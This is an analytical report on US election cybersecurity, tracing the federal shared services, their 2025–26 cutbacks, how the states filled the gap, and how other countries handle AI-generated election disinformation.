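The Senate Intelligence Committee also described a gap that no single level of government could close. State and local administrators were best placed to examine their own systems but often lacked the expertise, while federal agencies had it but could see little of the incoming traffic because the law restricts intelligence agencies' activities inside the United States. A shared service can close this gap if states give it access to their systems.

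At first, many election officials did not want federal help. On a call with state officials in August 2016, Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, raised the idea of designating elections as critical infrastructure, as dams and power grids are. The designation gives DHS no power over elections, but it gives election offices higher priority for voluntary help. Some state officials still feared a federal takeover. Johnson made the designation on January 6, 2017, and the next month the National Association of Secretaries of State voted to oppose it. Officials in one state told the committee that DHS did not recognize that securing an election differs from securing a power grid.

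In spring 2018, state and local officials told auditors from the DHS Office of Inspector General that a lack of trust was the main obstacle to asking for federal help (*Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure*, 2019). The services were free, which is consistent with distrust being a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. But DHS also had limited capacity to help. Daniel estimated that it could send four or five teams in 2016, and several states that wanted on-site tests in late 2017 faced waits of four months or more.

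### What improved, and who did the work

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, launched the EI-ISAC with federal money in February 2018. That November, Congress turned an existing part of DHS into CISA. According to Nextgov's *CISA "not well-positioned" to execute nationwide election security strategy in 2020* (2020), federal staff spent much of the time between the 2016 and 2018 elections winning over state officials before trying to win over local ones.

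The table compares conditions early in this effort with those near its end. Many of the figures come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's 2019 audit and its 2020 follow-up, *DHS Has Secured the Nation's Election Systems, but Work Remains*. The 2020 figures for sensors and membership come from a statement officials made in *Security Magazine*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who did most of the work |
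|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots with a paper record | About 82% (2016) | 95% (2020) | States, vendors and local staff |
| Intrusion sensors | 35 states and 23 counties (July 2018) | All 50 states and "numerous" counties (2020) | EI-ISAC, state staff and vendors |
| Local offices in the EI-ISAC | 849 (2018) | More than 2,700 (2020) | EI-ISAC |
| Cybersecurity assessments | 134 (fiscal 2017–18) | 225 (fiscal 2019–20) | DHS, later CISA |

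Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, gave the figures for paper records in a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2020. In 2016 five states had voted entirely on paperless machines, and nine more had used some. Delaware, Georgia and South Carolina replaced theirs statewide before the 2020 election. State governments chose the new equipment, companies supplied it, and county staff had to learn it and train poll workers. Part of the increase in paper records came from the pandemic, not security policy, because millions of people switched to mail ballots, which are on paper whatever machines a county owns.

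Albert sensors are a much clearer success for shared services. They monitor a network's traffic and raise an alert when something matches the signature of a known threat. According to the Oregon Secretary of State's *About the Albert Sensor* (2022), MS-ISAC staff update the signatures daily and watch the alerts around the clock. A county with a sensor therefore gets overnight monitoring that it could not have staffed itself.

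Route Fifty's *Protecting election registration sites from cyber intrusions* (2018) reported that state and local governments had used Albert sensors since 2010, and that there was a plan to have them on every state's registration site by the 2018 midterms. Arranging each installation took time because staff had to find the money, sign agreements with each state, work out which departments and vendors were involved, and configure the hardware. The Center for Internet Security (2019) reported that only five of the seven states in its pilot had working sensors by the end. Vendors sometimes had to help, as in Nebraska and four other states and territories, which used a software version developed with Election Systems & Software, the company behind their registration systems, according to StateScoop.

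Krebs told senators in August 2018 that sensors covered up to 98% of the country's voting infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with DHS's count a month earlier of 35 states with sensors. The figures may measure different things, since one sensor on a state network can cover registration data for every county in the state. Only 23 counties had sensors of their own.

The number of security assessments rose by two thirds between the two periods, but many came late. The inspector general's auditors examined 79 assessments with usable dates and judged that DHS had finished 42 of them too slowly to meet election offices' needs. One secretary of state asked in October 2017 for a test of whether staff would fall for phishing, and DHS completed it in January 2019, two months after the midterms. Shared services, like counties, can run short of staff. In May 2020 CISA had 132 field advisers, who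 also served hospitals, dams, chemical plants and the rest of the country's critical infrastructure. Krebs objected, in a statement reported by CyberScoop, that an audit published before Election Day could not account for everything CISA had done for the 2020 election.

Post-election audits depend least on central services. State law usually decides whether an audit happens, and local staff carry it out. As of August 2018, five states did no post-election audits and 14 did only incomplete ones.

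### Which local offices used the free services

GAO's *Election Security* (2020), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, shows how many local offices used the services available to them. The table compares its counts with later ones, mainly from Route Fifty's *How government is delivering better election security* (2020). The last column divides the later figure by GAO's total of about 10,300 jurisdictions.

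| Free service | Local offices, November 2019 | Mid-2020 | Share of jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posters and other security information tailored to the office | 1,202 | More than 5,500 | 53% |
| EI-ISAC membership | 2,267 | More than 2,700 | 26% |
| Weekly scans for known weaknesses | 161 | About 263 | 3% |
| Remote break-in tests | 44 | 131 | 1% |
| On-site assessments | 20 | 59 | Under 1% |

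These shares are rough. GAO counted services provided, so an office that received two tests is counted twice. The mid-2020 totals for scans and tests may also include some state offices. Dividing by CISA's count of 7,997 jurisdictions instead would raise every share by almost a third.

The more work a shared service required of local offices, the fewer of them used it. More than half the jurisdictions received material that CISA had largely prepared for them, and about a quarter joined a mailing and alert network, but very few had their systems tested. An on-site assessment took two weeks, one of them at the local office, and someone then had to fix the problems the testers found.

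Waiting lists can explain some of the low figures for tests, but not those for scans. CISA could start a scan within about a day, yet by mid-2020 only about 263 offices were receiving weekly scan reports. Local capacity is one likely reason, because a list of software weaknesses is of little use to a clerk who has nobody to repair them. It isn't the only one, since, as GAO noted, the state's technology department or a contractor may already have been doing the same work, and a small town may have no election system of its own on the internet to scan.

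The federal audits do not break membership down by size of jurisdiction, so they do not show what share of voters the members served. Because voters are concentrated in large jurisdictions, that share depends heavily on which offices joined. If the 2,700 members were the country's largest offices, they served more than 90% of its voters. If offices of every size had joined at the same rate, members would have served about 26%. The share was probably nearer the higher figure. In November 2020 StateScoop described the sensors as popular with states and bigger cities and counties but possibly less accessible to smaller governments. A RAND Corporation review, summarised by GAO, found that DHS had not tailored its services well enough to customers short of time and resources, such as local election offices.

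Protecting most voters but missing most offices could still leave elections vulnerable. Clerks in small towns often log in to the same statewide registration system as clerks in large counties, so an attacker may be able to use a password stolen from a small-town clerk, depending on how the state limits each account. One state official told the Senate committee that the worry was not large counties but the part-time registrar who was also the town's attorney and accountant and worked out of a 17th-century jail.

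States could improve local security without adding local staff. Officials in two of the eight states that GAO contacted said they had encouraged or required their local offices to join the EI-ISAC. CISA began offering remote penetration tests as a quicker alternative to on-site assessments, and its officials said smaller jurisdictions sometimes preferred them. In August 2020 the Center for Internet Security added a service that blocks government computers from connecting to web addresses known to carry phishing or ransomware, and it requires very little work from clerks after the first day.

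Time was short even at the state level. Officials in three states told GAO that they struggled to fit the free services around their elections. One of those states held seven to nine elections in years without a federal election.

### The 2020 election as a test

On November 12, 2020, federal, state and local officials and voting equipment companies issued a joint statement calling that month's election "the most secure in American history". No measure of election security goes back far enough to check that claim, and the signatories were praising defences they had built. The statement's narrower claims are more credible. The signatories said that they had no evidence of any voting system losing or changing votes, and that every state with a close presidential result had a paper record of each vote.

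It is harder to show that the new services were the reason. Most of the attempts in 2016 also failed, before the EI-ISAC or CISA existed. One state's firewall stopped an attacker who had tried SQL injection 1,500 times, and officials in another said intruders never got past its four layers of security. The committee concluded that Russian hackers had reached election systems in two of the 21 states DHS first identified as targets.

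Suppose Russia had tried the same 21 states again in 2020 and defences had not improved. If each state still had a two in 21 chance of a breach, independently of the others, the chance of no breach would be (19/21)²¹, or about 12%. A quiet election would then be fairly good evidence of better defences, though far from proof. But there is little sign that Russia repeated the attempt on that scale. In October 2018, DHS reported a growing volume of malicious activity, but it did not attribute any of it to a foreign adversary and had no complete baseline from earlier years. In August 2018, intruders made nine attempts on Vermont's online registration system, and all of them failed. If attackers mostly stay away, a quiet election is likely whatever the defences are like.

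These changes also came close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The EI-ISAC started in February 2018, Congress approved $380 million in grants the next month, and CISA followed in November, while several states were replacing their voting machines. All 50 states received grants and joined the EI-ISAC, so none can serve as a comparison. Only some local offices joined, but they chose to do so, and the most eager were probably better run to begin with.

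Federal auditors counted services and asked officials whether they were satisfied. Officials in seven of the eight states GAO contacted were very satisfied, which is good evidence that trust had recovered since 2017 but weak evidence about security. The evidence is even weaker for small offices, because the three local jurisdictions GAO contacted were the largest in their states. The Senate committee judged only that the department's work with the states had "likely" been effective, especially in states that used its assessments.

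DHS could have run a better test. In 2018 its technical team compared the weaknesses it had found in election systems with those in other sectors and saw no clear difference. Repeating the comparison in 2020, with EI-ISAC members separated from other offices, could have shown whether election systems had become more secure than systems in other sectors and whether members had improved faster than nonmembers.

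### Network defence and rumours in the age of AI

The centrally run parts of this response should work against some AI-enabled attacks. A language model can write a phishing email good enough to fool an experienced clerk, but the link in the email still has to open a web page. Once a central team blocks that page's address, the page will not load in any office that uses the service. Extending the block, or a new sensor signature, to one more office costs almost nothing. No plausible increase in a small town's budget would buy as much protection.

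AI does put more pressure on these services, because blocklists and signatures work by recognizing known threats and AI makes it easier to register new addresses and vary malicious code. A central team would need to spot and share new threats faster than it did in 2020, and a security assessment that arrives a year late is less useful when attackers can find weaknesses in hours. A state or vendor sometimes installs the fixes, but in many places the county technician has to do it.

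Central services were bound to do less well against rumours. In 2016 Daniel and his colleagues considered how an attacker might create an impression of chaos without changing any votes. In one scenario, the attacker filmed a real hack of a single voting machine, posted the video on YouTube and claimed to have hacked 100,000 machines the same way. Today an attacker could make the footage with a video generator, without a voting machine. Sensors would not detect this because it would not touch an election network.

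A shared service can still relay messages. The EI-ISAC handled reports of misinformation as well as cyberattacks in 2020, according to the Center for Internet Security's *The 2020 Elections Year in Review* (2021). Officials in one state told GAO that its contacts had helped them find the right person at social media companies. A similar network could give small offices the common channel to AI companies that they lack, but only the people who ran a particular counting room could say what had happened there.

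Events after the 2020 vote showed that a secure count may do little to settle public doubts. Five days after the joint statement, President Trump fired Krebs. Georgia's counties recounted about five million ballots by hand, which would have been impossible with the paperless machines the state used in 2016, and Joe Biden's win stood. In December, Trump's lawyers showed state legislators clips of security footage from a counting centre in Atlanta and alleged that workers had pulled suitcases of illegal ballots from under a table. State investigators watched the full recording and saw staff handling ordinary ballot containers. The footage was real, and misleading people with it required no AI. In Monmouth University polls, 32% of Americans attributed Biden's victory to fraud in both November 2020 and the following June.

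Those claims came from a sitting president, so a bigger staff in Atlanta would probably not have overcome them. Two of the local workers in the footage still received death threats. In the Brennan Center's 2025 survey, more than one in three local officials said they had been threatened, harassed or abused because of their job.

The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Tools & Resources* now gives election offices facts for answering rumours about the Albert sensors, which are a shared service. A county board that believes such a rumour can refuse a sensor, however good the analysts behind it are. The county's own election official is usually the person best placed to change the board's mind.

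## What happened when federal support was cut in 2025 and 2026?

In February 2025, the federal government began withdrawing much of its election security support. CISA suspended its election work and stopped funding the EI-ISAC. If federal shared services had been the decisive defence, the elections of 2025 and 2026 should have suffered without them. This is a rough test because every state lost the services at about the same time, leaving no comparison group, and many states began to replace them within months. AI tools also improved over the same period, which should have made any damage worse.

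### From the first cuts to Election Day 2026

The dates below come from press reports and the timeline in *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), by the Arizona Secretary of State's Office.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) pauses CISA's election work and puts election staff on leave |
| March 2025 | CISA ends about $10 million a year for the EI-ISAC and its sister network, the MS-ISAC |
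| November 4, 2025 | States and cities vote without CISA's Election Day situation room |
| July 10, 2026 | The White House fires two EAC commissioners |
| July 17, 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security offers states renewed help from CISA |
| August 10, 2026 | CISA holds a tense call with state election officials |
| September 24, 2026 | CISA publishes a security plan, 40 days before the midterms |
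| November 3, 2026 | The midterms take place with CISA largely absent |

NPR (2025) reported that the staff on leave included ten regional election security advisers, who had been the people counties could call to arrange a scan or an exercise. The FBI also disbanded its task force on foreign influence operations. O'Neill reports in *U.S. elections face security test as DHS cuts local cyber support* that the department barred CISA's remaining election staff from contacting state election officials, and that it had still not published the results of its review nine months after starting it. By October 2026 the administration had laid off or pushed out more than 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of the agency.

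The situation room had let election offices learn from one another during an emergency. In 2024, when envelopes of white powder reached offices in more than a dozen states, CISA's team sent other offices photographs of the envelopes and the handwriting. The EI-ISAC tried to run its own situation room in November 2025 but could not afford the software licences. Its chair, Paul Lux, who runs elections in Okaloosa County, Florida, told O'Neill that officials could no longer communicate nationally.

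Lux still thought federal help was necessary, and suggested in January 2026 that the EAC might provide it more successfully because its commissioners came from both parties. Six months later the White House fired the two Democratic commissioners, Ben Hovland and Thomas Hicks. A Republican commissioner, Christy McCormick, reportedly resigned (Johnson, 2026, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*).

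Federal help began to return that summer, too late for much of the preparation. State officials had hoped the August call would offer classified briefings or equipment tests, but they got a generic presentation that seemed more focused on 2028, participants told Votebeat's *‘I don’t trust you’*. One secretary of state compared the call to "security theater", PBS reported. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised a written plan by mid-August, but CISA released it on September 24. By then many offices had tested their equipment or paid someone else to. Geoff Hale, who worked on election security at CISA until the cuts, put the gap in shared information at 14 to 18 months.

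On Election Day 2024, CISA ran a war room and updated reporters every few hours. In 2026 it would be largely absent, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### The administration's reasons and what it still offered

A CISA spokesman told Votebeat in January 2026 that under President Biden the agency had gone beyond its legal authority, including by "electioneering and censorship", and that it had now returned to its core mission. Republicans in Congress had complained for years that CISA violated the First Amendment by working with state officials and social media companies against false election claims.

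That objection explains why the administration would end CISA's work on false information. It explains much less about the loss of network monitoring, penetration tests and briefings about foreign hackers, which restrict nobody's speech. In an internal memo, acting director Bridget Bean said the agency would concentrate on cyber and physical security, which would seem to include these services.

Some CISA services continued. Los Angeles County said the agency still supplied threat intelligence, monitoring and security tests, though local offices now had to pay for some of them (Karnowski and Smyth, 2025, *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections*). Orange County's registrar relied on state agencies and other county departments to make up for CISA's absence.

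The September plan lists free penetration tests, vulnerability scans, exercise materials and access to regional security advisers, and describes the department's support for election officials as consistent, according to *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026). Several secretaries of state disputed this in *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (Associated Press, 2026), which reported that penetration tests and live exercises had not been available to them. In July, a CISA official had privately told congressional staff that the agency had too few people to give its normal help before the midterms. The official's account fits the states' experience better than the plan does.

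Republican and Democratic officials disagreed more about how much the losses mattered than about what they had lost. NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* reports that Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, counted 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in the year of his interview. Iowa's Paul Pate, also a Republican, said his office had learned from CISA how to run exercises and could now teach others, but complained that security costs had "gone crazy". Denny Hoskins of Missouri was unconcerned and trusted the administration to handle attacks. Most of the Democrats reporters quoted were angrier, but Washington's Steve Hobbs described the August call as a positive step while asking for help that would last beyond the election.

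### How states filled the gap

The EI-ISAC survived as part of a paid service that the Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments. By late July 2026 it had members in 44 states (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez, *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted*). Some states pay for all their local offices, and in others each office must buy its own membership. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told House Democrats that at least 13 states had bought statewide access by April (*Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*, 2026). The service now has fewer staff, so members may be paying for less than they once received free.

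Other help came from public bodies that already had the skills. Georgia's emergency management agency scans and assesses election systems. Election officials in Florida and Michigan run tabletop exercises with universities and nonprofit groups. Pennsylvania turned to its state police and state homeland security office, and Colorado built its own threat monitoring. Arizona could call on its National Guard, and the state made $4.22 million available to its counties between 2024 and July 2026, partly from expiring federal pandemic money.

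Private companies filled some of the remaining gaps for a fee. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on penetration testing. If every state paid the same, the total would be $12.5 million, more than the roughly $10 million a year that CISA saved by ending its support for the two warning networks. These are different services, but the comparison suggests how quickly costs add up when 50 states separately buy what one agency used to provide.

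Nonprofits often help election offices for free. Former CISA specialists helped to start the Election Security Exchange, which gives the offices threat analysis and plain-language advice. But some state bans on private election money also bar offices from accepting free services, so counties in those states may have to pay for help that counties in other states get free.

Nobody has replaced the federal government's access to intelligence. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, told NOTUS that his state had found substitutes for almost everything except the federal briefings, which it could not buy. In 2020 the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies combined what they knew with reports from election officials to identify an Iranian influence campaign, then told officials about it in terms they could use. Colorado's Jena Griswold said in *State officials say the Trump administration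 has been absent on election security* that her staff can detect an attack on Colorado but do not know whether the same attack is under way in other states.

By the midterms, election offices had regained some shared view of threats. DiMolfetta reported that an election security center was collecting threat reports on Election Day, more than the EI-ISAC had managed a year earlier.

Most of these substitutes are also shared services, run by a state or a common body. The cuts therefore tested what happens when federal support ends, but not what would happen if small offices had to defend themselves without any outside help.

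### The offices that were left out

Only 6% of local officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey said the state and local response had fully replaced the federal support they lost, and three quarters said they had received no extra resources. The second figure may be too high, because a clerk might not count a membership bought by the state as an extra resource. Even so, the two answers together suggest that some local offices lost support that was not fully replaced.

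Eighty-nine percent of local officials planned to work with at least one other state or local agency on election security, usually the police or sheriff. Only 54% planned to work with a government technology agency, which would be more useful against phishing or a software flaw.

Lux expected the new fees to hit small and poor jurisdictions hardest, since large ones can employ their own security staff. He hoped to make special arrangements for offices that could not pay. Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025) warned that some small offices would hire help only as needed or go without.

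Small jurisdictions probably lost less than the list of cancelled services suggests, because few of them had used the more demanding ones. CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments for local jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024, Norden told the House Democrats. Even if each went to a different place, that is about 7% of the country's jurisdictions. A clerk in a town like Panton is more likely to have lost free alerts and an adviser to call. Vermont has replaced part of this for Panton by becoming the 13th state to buy statewide membership. A town of the same size would be worse off in a state that bought nothing, with no county technician to ask. The available figures do not show how many such towns there are.

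### Why Arizona did not call CISA

On June 23, 2025, hackers broke into the website that Arizona's candidates use to file for office. They replaced candidates' photographs with a picture of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of Iran's Islamic Republic. Security officials later said they were moderately confident that the attackers were Iranian or linked to Iran. The Arizona Secretary of State's Office took the site offline and worked with the state's homeland security department, the National Guard and a state intelligence centre. The attackers did not reach voter registration records or vote-counting systems.

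In earlier years the office would have called CISA quickly. This time it did not, and in *America's cybersecurity defenses are cracking* the secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, a Democrat, explained why, asking how he could reveal sensitive security details to an agency that had been "gutted and politicized". Accounts of what he did next differ. Norden told the House Democrats that Fontes delayed notifying CISA, while another news report said he alerted only state authorities. According to the office's own 2026 report, it ensured that DHS was notified. All three could be true if the department heard later or from another state agency, but the public accounts do not establish whether it did.

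The state contained the attack without much federal help, which counts against the idea that CISA was indispensable. But the attack was modest, since a defaced web page is much easier to notice than a quiet change to a database. The incident also doesn't show whether a CISA test beforehand would have found the weakness.

The larger problem was money at the state level. Before the attack, the office had asked the legislature for 11 new posts and got money for about two. Afterwards it asked for about $10 million up front and $3.5 million a year. The legislature did not provide it, though a committee approved $650,000 in January 2026 for temporary monitoring. The office makes this case in a report that asks the federal government for $32 million, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. The report also contains a note that some events in the July 2026 part of its timeline still need supporting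 documents. The budget requests are public record, though, and they show that the state system was short of funds, which no county clerk could have fixed.

### Help that officials do not trust

Arizona's decision suggests that distrust of the federal government can limit election defense, separately from a lack of money or skill. Officials had reason to worry about what the federal government would do with information they shared. In July 2026 the Justice Department wrote to all 50 states that it would prosecute any election official who knowingly kept noncitizens on the voter rolls. The department had sued Arizona in January for its unredacted voter list, and a federal judge dismissed the case in April. When Mullin offered CISA's help on July 17, he also threatened to withhold federal grants from states that would not check their voter rolls against a DHS database. On the August call, Fontes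 asked CISA's leaders why he should trust them when their boss had threatened to criminalise his work.

Early in the second Trump term, political appointees at DHS wanted CISA to acquire a voting machine in secret, hack it and report the results for the White House, according to two former officials cited in *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix and Clark, 2026). CISA was not to tell the manufacturer about any flaws it found, contrary to its usual practice. One of the former officials feared that the findings might later be used to discredit an election result. CISA's staff replied that they could not do it, partly because the people with the skills had just lost their jobs, and the appointees eventually gave up. Raw Story's reprint of the investigation, *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026), adds that some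 state officials feared the remaining agency was compromised.

Sneed and colleagues report that some offices obtained a CISA security assessment by not mentioning that it was for elections. Under the tests for a binding constraint, such workarounds suggest that the limit is real, since an office would not normally hide the purpose of a routine request.

Companies have also grown wary of CISA. According to Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026), three election technology firms said they had begun to withhold sensitive information from the agency. Some feared that someone might expose a weakness or use it against them. This could harm even states whose officials trust the administration completely. Missouri's secretary of state may welcome a call from DHS, but CISA cannot warn him about a flaw that the manufacturer has not disclosed.

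More money would not remove this limit. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joe Morelle, both Democrats, asked DHS in September 2026 to restore the EI-ISAC's funding, but they doubted that the administration could repair trust before November, according to OPB's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026). A binding promise about how federal agencies may use what states tell them would probably help Arizona more than a larger grant. In its list of questions for DHS, Arizona asks for that kind of protection and asks whether help depends on accepting unrelated election policies.

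CISA's experience after 2017 suggests that trust can recover, but slowly. The agency won over wary states through years of visits and a clear rule that its help was voluntary. Denise Merrill, who led the state officials' opposition in 2017 as Connecticut's secretary of state, came to value the partnership. She now thinks it could take generations to replace, if it can be replaced at all.

Despite this distrust, Arizona planned to accept federal help on Election Day, according to *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Ryan Macias, an election security consultant who has worked for CISA, suggested that states could accept a single scan or a physical inspection without sharing details of their weaknesses. That would preserve part of the service while the relationship recovers, though a scan can reveal a weakness to whoever runs it.

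### Why the midterms went ahead without a major breach

The 2026 midterms had no known major breach of election systems, and the cuts did not cause the damage many officials had feared. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for what to fund next.

Earlier investment is the best-supported explanation. Paper ballots, stronger networks and audit procedures remain in place when federal advisers go on leave. The second login step that protects most states' registration databases also works without CISA's help. Simon said that states were far more advanced than in 2016 even though federal policy had moved backwards. One person who works with election officials told Sneed and colleagues they were glad the cuts had come now and not a few years earlier.

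Some of these benefits will last longer than others. A paper ballot will be as good a record in 2030 as in 2026, but a warning about a hacker's current methods may be out of date within days. Training falls in between, because turnover among local officials is high and many of the people CISA trained will have left within a few years. A second election without federal support would therefore be a harder test than the first.

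Another possibility is that attackers held back. Hale had feared that Iran would attack, given its past attacks on elections and its war with the United States. Hoskins said that people tried to get into Missouri's election files every day. According to the September plan, attackers tried to get into statewide voter databases in all 50 states over the past decade, and are confirmed to have succeeded in at least 20. Attackers were clearly still interested, but routine attempts by criminals are different from a determined campaign by a foreign government, and there is no public evidence that such a campaign took place in 2026.

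CISA's count of breaches in at least 20 states over ten years comes to about two a year, including years when federal support was at its strongest. At that rate, three or four more would have occurred between January 2025 and Election Day 2026. Either defences had improved or some breaches had not yet come to light, and the cuts removed some of the people who would have looked for them. The calculation is crude because the count may include minor intrusions and leaves out repeat breaches in the same state.

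The political result may have helped too. Officials had also prepared for federal interference in the vote, but it never came. Experts told Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, that decisive margins helped because a heavy defeat is harder to challenge than a narrow one. A close result would have put much more pressure on the evidence local offices keep and on their ability to explain it.

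Most states could manage without the federal services for one election cycle. That weakens the claim that those services were decisive, but it does not show that local capacity is the binding constraint, because most local offices received no additional resources and their elections also went ahead safely. A more informative test would compare how quickly offices in the 13 states that bought statewide membership, and similar offices elsewhere, learned of a new threat and fixed the weakness. However, the states that bought membership may have been better run to begin with.

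## Do countries with central election authorities defend better against AI?

The federal cuts did not show how much a strong central authority adds, since states found substitutes for many of the lost services, but other countries offer some evidence. In Brazil and South Korea, the election management body (the authority that runs or supervises a country's elections) has its own specialists and can make platforms remove a fake. In the United Kingdom and Germany, local government staff run the voting, as town clerks do in Vermont. If small offices struggle mainly because they cannot afford the skills they need, countries that pool the work should cope better with generative AI.

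### Capacity and the quality of elections

Researchers have found capacity hard to compare across countries. In *Building Better Elections*, James, Garnett and colleagues (2020) surveyed election management bodies in 27 European countries but could not compare their budgets directly, because each budget covers different tasks. Even "central" and "local" are hard to define. Of 24 countries that answered a question about regional and local election bodies, seven said these were accountable to the national body, three called them autonomous, and ten described some other arrangement.

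*Evaluating electoral management body capacity* (Garnett 2019) scored the websites of election bodies in 99 countries by how well they covered the bodies' main functions. Websites are sensible to measure for AI threats too, because voters and chatbots both use them to find the right polling place. But a national website's score is little evidence of the quality of a town clerk's page.

The fullest statistical test is *Are polarised elections the hardest to deliver?* (James and Garnett, 2023). James and Garnett scored how well each country ran its elections between 2012 and 2021, using experts' answers to eight questions, such as whether officials were fair and whether information about voting was widely available. Their measure of capacity comes from a separate expert survey. They controlled for national income per head, the quality of democracy and the general effectiveness of government.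 The table converts their results to points out of 100.

| Difference between two otherwise similar countries | Difference in election score |
|---|---|
| One point more capacity | +5 |
| One point more independence in practice | +6 |
| One point better control of corruption | +5 |
| One point more political polarisation | −1 |
| A legally independent election body instead of a government department | +1 (could be chance) |

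Elections tend to be better run where the election authority has more capacity and is independent in practice. The authority's formal legal status makes no clear difference, and neither does national income after controlling for the other factors.

These results support the view that capacity matters, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Experts supplied both the scores and the capacity ratings, and an expert who has just watched a smooth election may rate the body that ran it as well resourced. James and Garnett also assume that capacity improves elections rather than the reverse. Their data end in 2021, before most people had used generative AI.

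The study does not test whether central administration works better than local administration. Its five highest scorers are Finland, Costa Rica, Switzerland, Denmark and Taiwan. Costa Rica has a national election tribunal, while local authorities run elections in Switzerland and Denmark, so countries can score highly under either arrangement. Garnett and James (2025), in *Electoral Management*, name centralisation, independence and capacity as sources of variation between countries. But James looked for research on the effects of centralising a decentralised system and found no published studies.

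### When Britain centralised two referendums

James therefore studied two 2011 referendums in the United Kingdom, where local government appoints a returning officer to run the poll in each area. For these referendums, the Electoral Commission, the national regulator, had unusual powers to direct the returning officers. It prescribed staffing levels, polling station sizes and dates for posting ballots, and collected checklists in the weeks before the vote. For *The Effects of Centralising Electoral Management Board Design*, James interviewed 74 local officials in 41 organisations and four people at the commission and other national bodies.

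Central oversight caught local mistakes. One Welsh authority had used the wrong electoral register and failed to send about 900 poll cards. The commission noticed, and the authority fixed the problem within 48 hours. For the second referendum, the commission rated 47 of 400 local counting officers as high risk and visited all 47. By April 6, a month before the vote, only three still had that rating.

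The directions also cost money. One authority estimated that it had spent about £40,000 more because of them. Another, north of Glasgow, had to send an employee on a 500-mile round trip to Yorkshire to watch a printer at work. Some officials resented being told how to do a job they knew better than the commission did. That may matter for later elections, since James, Loeber and colleagues (2019) found in *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?* that elections run better where staff have less stress and more say in decisions.

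Officials reported costs more often than benefits, but they had reason to notice the extra work, and only the commission was well placed to see errors across the country. James considers the loss of morale the firmest finding but adds that it might fade as people get used to the system. For AI-enabled threats, the case suggests that a central body is good at catching local offices' mistakes but is a poor substitute for local staff's knowledge of their area.

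### Five countries compared

The next table shows the main differences between five countries. None of them publishes a budget for AI threats to elections that would allow a fair comparison, so the third column lists arrangements instead of sums.

| Country | Who runs elections | Staff for AI threats | Power to order removal | Election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Superior Electoral Court and regional courts | Expert council, joint monitoring centre | Yes | President, October 2026 | Clear win; loser alleged fraud |
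| South Korea | National Election Commission | Monitoring team with detection software | Yes | President, June 2025 | Clear win; main rival conceded |
| United Kingdom | Local returning officers | Detection pilot planned for May 2026 | No | Parliament, July 2024 | Clear win; main rival conceded |
| Germany | Municipalities, under state and federal returning officers | Government unit on foreign manipulation | No | Parliament, February 2025 | Result stood; one small party sought a recount |
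| Romania | National authority, temporary central bureau and local bureaus | Mainly the intelligence services | Weak in 2024, stronger in 2025 | President, November 2024 | Court annulled the first round |

The two countries with the most locally run elections had calmer aftermaths, while two of the three centralised ones had serious disputes. The countries differ in too many other ways to conclude that centralisation causes disputes, but the table does not support the idea that a central authority is enough.

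### Brazil

Brazil's electoral courts run elections and judge disputes about them. In February 2024 the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. Candidates who broke the ban could lose the right to stand or, if already elected, their office. Platforms became liable if they failed to promptly remove certain kinds of illegal content.

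By 2026 the court had added staff and partners. In August the TSE (2026) announced a council of experts from ten fields to advise its president on disinformation and AI, and it signed an agreement on good AI practice with the federal attorney general's office. *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026) reported that the court was also relying on cooperation with platforms. No American county and few states could assemble this much help.

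The legal response was slower. On July 25 former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, addressed his party's convention as an AI-generated avatar with a synthetic voice and endorsed his son Flávio for president. The electoral court, which had written its deepfake ban more than two years before its ruling, had to decide whether the avatar was a deepfake. It ruled on September 1, 38 days after the speech, and found nothing to punish (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*).

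Under the ruling, AI-made content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording and its purpose is to alter a person's image or voice. The ban covers only election propaganda, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). The decision could determine the outcome of more than 50 other cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026). One court settled the definition for the whole country, which 26 American states with separate laws cannot do. But the campaign began on August 16, and for two weeks nobody knew exactly what the law prohibited.

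A week before the runoff, the court barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from reposting content it had ordered removed, and froze paid promotion until the vote (Morales, 2026, *Court Bars Nikolas and Marçal From Reposting*). The order suggests that removing a post once is not enough when well-known people can repost it.

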